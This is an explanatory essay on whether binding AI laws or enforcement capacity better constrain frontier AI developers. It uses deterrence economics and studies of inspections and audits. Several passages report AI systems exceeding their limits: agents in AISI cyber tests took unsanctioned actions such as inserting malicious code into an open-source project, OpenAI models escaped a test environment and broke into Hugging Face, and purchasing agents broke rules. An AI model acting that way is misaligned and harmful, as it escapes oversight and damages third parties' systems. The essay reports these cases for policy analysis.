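# Does enforcement capacity matter more than legal form in governing frontier AI?

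## What are legal form and enforcement capacity?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments oversee these companies in two main ways. Some pass laws that require developers to assess and reduce the dangers of their models. Others set up technical bodies that test the models with the developers' agreement. A government can pass a law but have hardly anyone to check compliance, or it can employ skilled testers without a law that requires testing. Any government short of money and parliamentary time has a practical reason to ask which of the two does more to change what developers do.

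The European Union started with legal duties and Britain with technical capacity. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate those providers, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Britain meanwhile had the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, compared with 38 people in the safety team of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act against model providers. But Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and AISI is not a regulator, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in its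 November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

### Legal form

Legal form is whether a rule binds by law, by contract, or only by a promise that the developer may withdraw. Lawyers usually describe this as the difference between "hard" and "soft" law. Much of the detail in the distinction comes from scholars of international relations, because agreements between states vary so much in strength. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides it into obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means that the rule is legally binding, precision means that it defines unambiguously the conduct it requires, and delegation means that a third party, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret and apply it. Law is hard when all three, or at least obligation and delegation, are high, and it softens as any of them weakens.

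Obligation, precision and delegation can vary separately. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to outside bodies. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is loosely worded but backed by strong courts. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became binding in August 2025, but most of the delegated authority over them came a year later. Under this scheme, they were softer law in their first year than in their second, although the duties stayed the same.

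Much of AI governance falls between binding and non-binding, so a scale with four steps describes it better than a binary does. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes legal positivists as holding that a rule is either binding or not. They have a point when a developer wants to leave a testing arrangement, because the law either penalises leaving or does not.

A statute is at the top of the scale. Next comes a contract, which binds the developer by agreement and can usually be enforced only by the other party. A government department that buys a model could write testing duties into the contract, and if the developer breached them, the department could seek damages or cancel, but not impose a fine. The third step is a pledge inside a legal scheme, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and Meta has not. The AI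 Act's duties still apply to Meta, and Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories can expect more requests for information. If a provider offers commitments during talks about a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most powerful models), the Commission can make them legally binding.

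The free-standing pledge is at the bottom. AISI's access to unreleased models falls into this category. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share these models and relies on their goodwill.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition. If "hard law" meant law that people follow, it would work by definition, and nobody could test whether it does. They also separate form from content, since a declaration with no legal force can contain the same words as a treaty. They do not hold that harder law is better, because softer arrangements are easier to agree on and suit cases where nobody yet knows the right rule.

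### Enforcement capacity

Enforcement capacity is an overseer's means of finding breaches and acting on them. It has several parts, most of which an outsider can observe.

Staff are the easiest part of enforcement capacity to count, but a headcount can mislead because what matters is how many people have the technical skill to examine a frontier model. The AI Office had 145 people in July 2026, about half of them in the two teams for compliance and safety. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that refused a request for help with a biological weapon and gave way only after AISI's staff had sent it thousands of automated prompts. An inspector with a checklist would have recorded only the refusal. Enforcement also takes money for staff and computing power, and budgets vary widely. AISI has £66 million a year, while its American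 counterpart was to receive about $10 million in 2026.

A testing body with staff, skill and money still needs access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported the reversal in October. The interruption reduced AISI's capacity even though its staff and budget stayed the same.

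Access also varies in depth. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while AISI says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". These accounts are hard to reconcile unless companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details of training.

A law also does not guarantee access to models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to obtain some frontier models. One was Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April and kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI, which relies on voluntary access, had published its findings on Mythos six days after the announcement. The AI Office was still trying to obtain the model in July, though its statute did not yet let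 it demand access.

An overseer can lose its independence to the companies it oversees, which is the usual meaning of capture, or to politicians who have their own reasons to want a model released or held back. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, which deals with the first danger. The second has arisen at the American centre, a small division of the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since 2026. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to transfer three of its senior officials to the White House. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

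The last part of enforcement capacity is willingness to act, which can be seen only when a regulator uses its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Christoph had argued in May that whether the Office used such requests routinely or only in exceptional cases would affect how seriously providers took the whole scheme.

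A shortage of staff slows an overseer down, but a complete lack of access or of willingness to enforce can make the other parts of enforcement capacity nearly useless.

### What makes verification real

Verification is checking by someone other than the developer, with enough access to catch a false or mistaken statement. Access is the harder condition to meet. To check the model itself, an outside firm must be able to repeat the developer's tests or run different ones, not just read the results and confirm that they are complete.

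It also matters who chooses the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since AISI is neither part of a company nor selected by one. But the claim is mostly right, because companies decide whether AISI gets access to a model at all.

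Tests that AISI ran in July 2026 give an idea of how useful deep access is. AISI put AI agents through cyber exercises with internet access and with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The safeguards would have hindered a tester limited to the commercial version. However, the test conditions also make it hard to say how the models would behave for ordinary customers.

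Verification can succeed without changing anything, because a finding must then reach someone who can act on it. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. The Commons committee says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

### Four combinations

Combining legal form with enforcement capacity gives four categories. "Higher" and "lower" describe capacity relative to other AI overseers; capacity in all four categories might look low by the standards of aviation or medicines regulation.

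| | Lower capacity | Higher capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding rule** | EU rules for general-purpose models, August 2025 to 1 August 2026: duties in force, but no power to investigate or fine and poor access to some models | The same EU rules since 2 August 2026: power to demand documents and models, two specialist teams, first formal requests sent |
| **Voluntary regime** | CAISSI in the United States: tests by agreement, small budget, doubtful independence | AISI in Britain: tests by agreement, large technical team, early access to leading models |

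The top right cell is the weakest fit, because the AI Office belongs there only by comparison with its own first year, and its safety team is still much smaller than AISI's. None of Brussels, London and Washington yet has both a binding rule for frontier developers and a technical staff of AISI's size. CAISI's place is easier to defend, because ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it tiny and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

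A body's legal form and enforcement capacity can change. The AI Office changed cells on a date fixed by statute, and it should gain more capacity in 2027, when the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two teams, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AISI's capacity fell for 17 days. AISI may also gain a stronger legal form. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the British government once promised binding rules for the most powerful models and a statutory footing for the institute. In November 2026, the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps. However, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a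 trusted technical body, which would mean losing some capacity in exchange for a stronger legal form.

### What counts as constraint

An arrangement constrains a developer when it changes what the developer does. This is a stricter test than compliance. A company that had already published a safety framework (its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger) can meet much of the publication duty in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, with a document it would have written anyway. Similarly, states often sign treaties that commit them to what they already intended to do, and their record of compliance then looks excellent. Christoph has a related worry about the EU, that the Act might produce paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement but provides no useful information about safety.

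A company can be constrained without a legal duty. When AISI's testers break through a model's safeguards, they share the results and the company tries to fix the fault. This counts as constraint, provided the company would not have found the fault in time by itself.

The proviso is often hard to check. For example, it is uncertain how much the White House request of September 2026 changed Anthropic's conduct. Developers withheld models they had usually shared, which suggests that a mere request constrained them. But Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

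### Why the comparison is difficult

Laws and budgets tend to change together. The Commission asked for extra staff for the AI Office because the office had new powers to exercise. In the United States, a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would both put the federal testing centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If developers behave differently after such a change, the statute and the money explain it equally well. The best evidence comes from periods when one changes and the other mostly does not. The AI Office's powers grew in August 2026, months before the new posts were due, and AISI lost and regained access with no change in its legal position. Both cases are useful, but the first period is short and the second lasted only 17 days.

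The next difficulty is that official records leave out breaches that go undetected. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". If OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, it might never have entered the official record. Suppose that developers commit 20 breaches a year under each of two regimes, and that one overseer finds half of them while the other finds one in twenty. The first will record ten breaches and the second will record one, so the industry under the weaker overseer will appear better behaved. A low count of violations is therefore poor evidence that a regime works unless we also know how hard anyone searched.

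Firms that volunteer also differ from firms that do not. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI early access to their main models, while Meta stayed out of the EU code and X signed only its chapter on safety and security. If companies in a voluntary scheme turn out to be more careful, the scheme may have made them so, or careful companies may have been more likely to join. A statute also covers reluctant companies, so its average results reflect a group that is harder to govern. Volunteers may also be cooperating partly to avoid a law. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in 2026 but declined to rule out legislation, so even AISI's free-standing agreements may depend partly on the prospect of a statute.

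## How do detection and penalties combine to change a firm's behaviour?

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that paper, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in another way. The probability of conviction, p, and the punishment, f, both discourage offending. Only convicted offenders are punished, so the expected punishment is p × f. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $100.

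For someone who is indifferent to risk, only the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty matters. A government could therefore save money by catching very few offenders and fining them enormous sums, because police and courts cost money, while a fine only transfers it from the offender to the public. Judges tended to believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In Becker's framework, that is true only if offenders enjoy taking risks. Early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported the judges' view.

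Becker also noticed that rare but harsh punishment appeals to politicians. He suggested that constant pressure to keep police spending down could explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often had severe penalties and a low chance of conviction. A legislature that passes an AI law with large fines and few inspectors saves money in the same way.

Economists who study pollution have adapted the model to firms. In the simplest version, a firm complies if doing so costs no more than the probability of inspection multiplied by the fine (Heyes 2000, *Implementing Environmental Regulation*).

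### A version for AI developers

A frontier developer can also lose customers, investors and staff, so the model needs a term for losses outside the law. The developer complies when

G < p × (s × F + R)

G is the gain from the breach, such as the money and time the developer saves by skipping a safeguard. Someone able to act on the breach detects it with probability p. Detection leads to a legal sanction with probability s, and F is the size of the legal penalty. R is the commercial and reputational loss that follows detection, whether or not a regulator acts.

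Legal form determines F, because a developer that breaks a free-standing promise owes nothing. It also affects s, since a court can apply a clear statute more easily than a vague one, and p, since a regulator with the power to demand documents and models can see what a developer might otherwise withhold. Enforcement capacity affects p and s, because inspectors find breaches, and lawyers and technical experts turn the findings into cases that survive an appeal.

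R depends mostly on publicity. If AISI finds a fault and tells only the company and a few agencies, customers have nothing to react to, and R is close to zero.

The formula leaves out a lot. It treats the breach as a single yes-or-no decision and the developer as indifferent to risk. It also gives R the same value with and without a law, which probably makes voluntary regimes look better than they should, because customers may think worse of a company that broke the law than of one that missed a voluntary target.

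### A worked example

The amounts and probabilities in this example are invented. A developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion would gain $200 million by skipping a safeguard. The maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 3% of turnover, the same percentage as in the AI Act. Half of all detected breaches lead to the maximum fine and the rest to none, so the expected fine after detection is $750 million. Detection also costs the developer $300 million in lost business.

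| Regime | p | s × F | R | Expected cost of the breach | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule, few inspectors | 5% | $750m | $300m | $52.5m | Skips the safeguard |
| Voluntary regime, strong testers | 50% | $0 | $300m | $150m | Skips the safeguard |
| Binding rule, strong testers | 50% | $750m | $300m | $525m | Keeps the safeguard |

The voluntary regime makes the breach almost three times as costly as the weakly policed law does, but neither is enough by itself.

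The weak law and the voluntary regime deter equally when 0.5 × R = 0.05 × ($750 million + R), which gives an R of about $83 million. The voluntary regime deters more only if the developer would lose more business than that when a breach is detected. This break-even point rises with the expected fine and falls as the voluntary testers get better at finding breaches. A developer whose business customers can easily switch to a rival might lose far more than $83 million. If customers do not care about the breach, R is zero and the voluntary regime has no deterrent effect, however good its testers are.

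Two regimes can deter equally and still deter too little. The developer would keep the safeguard only if R exceeded $400 million under the voluntary regime, or $3.25 billion under the weak law.

Because p multiplies everything in the brackets, the value of any reform depends on the regime already in place. Under the weak law, doubling the maximum fine adds only $37.5 million to the expected cost of a breach, while raising p from 5% to 15% adds $105 million. Under the voluntary regime, even perfect detection would add only $150 million, while a statute with the same fine would add $375 million. If the real numbers are similar, Britain would gain more deterrence from a statute than from better testing, and the EU would gain more from inspectors than from larger fines.

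### Why larger fines cannot always make up for weak detection

With p at 5%, the developer in the example would keep the safeguard only if the maximum fine reached $7.4 billion, nearly 15% of turnover. Legislatures usually cap fines well below the level such a calculation requires, partly because severe penalties that regulators rarely impose look arbitrary. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns. Heyes cites American evidence that large companies lower this limit by putting their most hazardous work into subsidiaries with few assets. Price-fixing raises the same problem. Joseph Harrington's *Comment on Antitrust Sanctions* (2010) summarises the view of Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright that corporate fines cannot be high enough to deter collusion, and that governments should rely more on penalties for individuals, especially debarment.

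Raising F can also lower s and p. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh. A larger fine also gives a firm more reason to spend on lawyers and concealment. Heyes gives the example of a factory that builds "sanitized areas", clean but useless parts of the plant that make an inspector less likely to come across the illegal outlet. More frequent inspections can encourage such spending, while more thorough ones discourage it, so Heyes argues for fewer but more thorough inspections than the simple model suggests.

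Large fines may also discourage firms from reporting their own accidents. An oil tanker captain who faces ruin for a spill has a reason to keep quiet, which would delay the clean-up. A very large automatic fine might have made OpenAI less likely to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. The usual remedy is to punish concealment much more heavily than the accident, even if this means a smaller fine for the accident.

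Fines have a more basic limit when the harm is irreversible. If a breach could cause $1 trillion of damage and the developer owns $100 billion, it can lose at most $100 billion, so the other $900 billion does not affect its decision. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the inability to pay as one of four factors in choosing between liability after an accident and safety rules that apply beforehand. The others are the chance that nobody sues, the administrative cost, and whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk. Developers usually know more about their models than governments, which favours liability. But Shavell also concludes that the law should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment.

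A fine cannot undo the deaths a catastrophe causes, so what matters is the chance that someone finds the breach and stops the release before the harm happens. An overseer that reliably discovers breaches a year later has a high probability of detection (p in the formula). That may deter some developers, but it cannot stop one that goes ahead.

### Why firms comply when fines are low

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American firms seemed to comply with pollution controls more often than expected fines alone would explain. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, quote his three observations: inspections were infrequent, most states rarely fined the violators they found, and yet firms seemed to comply much of the time. In Connecticut, according to Heyes, officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with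 an average penalty of $221, so the expected fine for a known violation was less than $6.

Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat firms according to their records. For example, a regulator might sort firms into a good group and a bad group. A firm in the good group pays nothing if an inspector catches it in a violation, but it moves to the bad group, where the next violation brings the maximum fine. It can return to the good group by passing an inspection. For a firm in the bad group, avoiding the fine and regaining lenient treatment can together outweigh the cost of complying, even when that cost is larger than the fine. Firms may then comply much of the time even if the regulator never collects a fine.

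This explanation depends on some strong assumptions. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that it may fail if firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the idea in the laboratory and found that participants changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts.

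*Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) proposes that regulators may also tolerate violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Suppose that each of two rules costs a firm $15 million to follow and the maximum fine for breaking either is $10 million. If the regulator punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays $20 million. If the regulator overlooks one violation as long as the firm follows the other rule, the firm follows one rule and pays only $15 million.

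There may be less to explain than Harrington thought. In the Norwegian records that Nyborg and Telle examined, about 79% of inspections found at least one violation, but officials considered prosecution after only about 3% of inspections. Most of the violations were minor. Firms given one of the two worst assessments received one of the two best at their next inspection in 76% of cases. The regulator normally sent a warning letter first and kept prosecution for firms that failed to respond, some of which paid several hundred thousand euros. Firms broke the rules that carried little risk and mostly stopped when the threat became serious, as Becker's model predicts. The American compliance figures are also doubtful. Heyes reports a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, that only 3% of the polluters officially classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits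 really were.

So a regulator that collects few fines is not necessarily weak. The firm's expectation of what will happen next time matters more, and a regulator that deals repeatedly with the same few AI developers is well placed to shape that expectation.

### Escalating sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend something close to the Norwegian practice. Their "enforcement pyramid" starts with persuasion. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. The regulator becomes lenient again once the firm begins to cooperate. Most cases should end at the bottom of the pyramid, because the firm knows that harsher penalties can follow.

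The small sanctions in the middle matter because a regulator with only one drastic power can seldom use it. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, the public will not accept that punishment for an ordinary breach, and the station knows it. In the formula, F is huge but s is almost zero. Penalties that grow with resistance also discourage delay. Without them, even a firm that intends to comply eventually can save money by negotiating for years first.

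Ayres and Braithwaite offer at best suggestive evidence that powers regulators hardly ever use can deter firms. They describe a study of 96 Australian agencies that identified a group of "benign big guns", which had enormous powers, such as closing down an insurer or stopping production on an oil rig, but almost never used them. The threat alone may have made companies cooperate, but an agency captured by its industry would also leave its powers unused, and the study could not measure how effective the agencies were.

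A regulatory pyramid needs both legal form and enforcement capacity. AISI can try to persuade a company, but if that fails it can do little more than publicise the problem or raise it with ministers. A regulator with the statutory power to impose heavy fines but few technical staff can escalate, but it may not be able to tell whether the company has responded to the first warning.

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a purely profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once. This mostly does not apply to frontier developers, which deal with regulators repeatedly because they release one model after another. But if a release could cause a catastrophe, a regulator that starts with persuasion may not get another chance to prevent it.

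### Norms and professional duty

Some firms comply without any threat. Braithwaite interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including nursing homes. Where inspectors never prosecuted, for-profit homes quite often agreed to costly improvements, and their managers gave reasons such as "because it is the law". Executives of large companies also cared about their reputations even when bad publicity had not hurt profits. Some of these statements were surely insincere, as Ayres and Braithwaite accept, but the spending on improvements is harder to dismiss.

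One way to include such motives is to subtract from G the value the firm places on complying for its own sake. Legal form can then matter even when p is zero, because some managers who would ignore a guideline will obey a statute. Professional duty can similarly lead people to follow a voluntary standard. Ayres and Braithwaite mention pharmaceutical scientists who felt bound by scientific integrity and company lawyers who felt bound by professional ethics.

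Shimshack (2014) writes in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* that environmental laws are "largely nonbinding guidance" without monitoring and enforcement. The nursing home evidence suggests this is slightly too strong. However, inspectors are still needed alongside norms. Gray and Shimshack's (2011) review of the field evidence, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, found that enforcement reduces emissions as well as recorded violations.

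Chester Bowles, drawing on experience with American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if the 5% faced a credible threat of punishment. These figures are one official's impression, but if they are roughly right, punishing the few evaders matters mainly for its effect on the majority. Punishing everyone could backfire. Heyes cites Bruno Frey's theory of "motivational crowding-out", which holds that people become less willing to do something voluntarily when others try to force them. It is also uncertain how far lessons from nursing homes apply to frontier AI, where competition between developers can make the gain from cutting corners much larger.

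### When a firm does not know whether it is in breach

Becker's model works best for offenders who know they are breaking the law, as a burglar does. A developer with a duty to reduce serious risks may not know whether its safeguards are good enough, either because the rule is vague or because nobody fully understands the AI model.

A vague rule weakens deterrence if the developer thinks its conduct is probably legal. For the developer in the example that faces both a binding rule and strong testers, the expected cost of skipping the safeguard is $525 million. If it believes there is only a 30% chance that skipping the safeguard is a breach, the expected cost falls to $157.5 million, and it skips the safeguard. Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect, because a firm that fears a mistaken penalty may do more than the law requires.

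A developer's ignorance about its own model is harder to correct. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave AI agents purchasing tasks. The agents' instructions included an environmental regulation, and certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. Compliance varied by 46 percentage points across models under identical conditions, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would break the rule. The experiment tested the conduct of AI agents, not companies' legal compliance, but it suggests that a developer can easily be wrong about how its own product will behave.

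Testing does not always establish whether there has been a breach, because a regulator sees only a sample of a model's behaviour. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that a model may fail on one sample and pass on another. The regulator also has to prove the breach while knowing less about the model than the developer does, which lowers s.

A penalty cannot deter a breach that the developer does not know about. The threat of a penalty can make the developer search harder for faults, but mainly if someone else is likely to find them anyway. If the developer's own tests are the only way to discover a fault, and the law punishes only known breaches, a heavy penalty gives the developer a reason not to run the tests.

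Outside testers can help even when there is no penalty (F and R are both zero), since a company that learns of a dangerous fault from AISI may well fix it. A voluntary regime can therefore achieve more than the formula implies when developers are unaware of a problem rather than unwilling to fix it. The formula is more reliable for duties with a clear yes-or-no answer, such as SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework, because a developer always knows whether it has published one.

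## How well do binding rules work with and without inspectors?

The deterrence model predicts that firms will mostly ignore a binding rule if nobody is likely to catch them breaking it. Economists have tested this in workplace safety and pollution control, where some firms get more attention from the regulator than others. Since the same law applies to every firm in these studies, researchers can attribute differences in behaviour to enforcement. However, every regulator studied had at least some inspectors, so the studies cannot show what firms would do under a law with none. Some recent digital laws come closer to that case.

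### Random inspections in California

Simply comparing inspected and uninspected firms is misleading because inspectors often go where accidents have happened, which makes inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not inspectors visit, which can make a useless inspection look effective.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which made a better comparison possible. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26%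 lower injury costs. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. In the late 1980s the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. An AI regulator that improves incident reporting may also see recorded incidents rise at first, even if developers are becoming safer.

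The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The effect on sales is unclear, because the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

The agency chose firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and number of employees. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review rates the study's evidence as "moderate". The firms were also small, with 34 employees on average, and each had a single site. But *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found a similar result in a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of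 9%.

These figures measure the effect of one visit. The uninspected firms knew that an inspector might come, so the figures exclude any effect of the general threat of inspection. They also do not show why a visit works. Levine mentions that a firm may correct a violation, learn something from the inspector or become more aware of safety. Only some of these effects come from deterrence, and an inspector without legal powers could produce the rest.

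### Fines and publicity

After an inspector finds a violation, the regulator must still decide how to respond. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills that had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month. The records ran from 1988 to 1996 and covered 23 state and federal regulators. A mill that lied in its reports risked criminal penalties, including prison for the employees responsible. If the reports were honest, regulators knew about nearly every violation. Mills were less sure whether a violation would lead to a fine, and it seldom did.

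One additional fine against a mill reduced the violation rate across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. The mills that had not been fined responded almost as strongly as the one that had. Their response alone accounted for a 64% fall in the first year and about 27% in the second. Apparently, managers saw another mill fined and concluded that the regulator had become more willing to punish. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect, which mostly disappeared after a year. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

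The two-thirds reduction is large, but only a little over 2% of the mills were in violation in an average month, so the rate would fall to roughly 0.7%. Regulators also didn't impose the fines at random. A regulator that starts fining mills may also be getting stricter in other ways, and the mills may be reacting to that too.

A more serious worry is that a fine might make other mills lie. If mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, that would suggest they hid violations at other times, but Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference. This is reassuring, although mills could also have passed this test by quickly cleaning up for visits, which inspectors had to discuss with managers beforehand.

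The finding about notices seems to conflict with Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which regulators begin with persuasion and warnings. In Norway, most firms with poor assessments improved after a warning letter. The results may differ because Norwegian firms expected prosecution if they ignored the letter, while American mills had learned that a formal notice often led to no further action. If so, a regulator has to impose fines occasionally for its warnings to work.

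Publicity can spread the effect of a fine to other workplaces. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about violations that led to fines of at least $40,000 and sending them to local media and trade publications (Safety+Health, *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020). Workplaces with fines just below and just above $40,000 should otherwise be similar, so comparing them isolates the effect of the press release. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff to study how other workplaces reacted. Its sample included 150,000 inspections, according to Benevit's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*

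After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, other workplaces broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. JLC's *Study: OSHA Violation Press Releases Increase Compliance* reports a 73% improvement in compliance. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement without publicity. Employers seem to have feared that their workers would respond to bad publicity in costly ways. The American Economic Association's summary of the research notes that the effect may therefore be weaker where unions and local newspapers have declined.

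OSHA could publicise a violation only after an inspector had found it, so the figure of 210 does not show that publicity can replace inspectors. The method also measures the effect of publicity only for fines near $40,000, and the effect may differ in much larger cases. Still, a regulator that keeps its findings private, as AISI often does, gives up a cheap way to influence other firms.

### Who pays the auditor

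The western Indian state of Gujarat has relied partly on private auditors since 1996, when its High Court required plants with high pollution potential to send the state regulator an audit every year. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. According to people in the business, a plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit cost far more, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

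In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeated ones were paid more.

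The remaining plants kept the old system, and towards the end of the experiment the colleges repeated readings at a sample of them too. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low figure. The auditors reported about 37% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found about 10% in that range.

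The new audit system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement was not simply the result of attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest audits exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties. In the past, the regulator had threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in less than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

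The experiment did not change the plants' legal duties or the penalties for pollution. More than a decade after the court's order, a binding rule with severe penalties was still producing unreliable paperwork, and better verification made the rule work. But the plants also had a reason to care about accurate audits, because the regulator punished extreme violations. The same auditors might have achieved much less if the regulator had been unable to close plants.

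The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The bonuses probably helped, since the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began. The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. With the most extreme readings capped, the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Two years may also be too short for plants to learn to corrupt the people who checked the auditors. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

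### Why twice as many inspections did little

In a second experiment during the same period, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled how often the regulator's own inspectors visited one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly.

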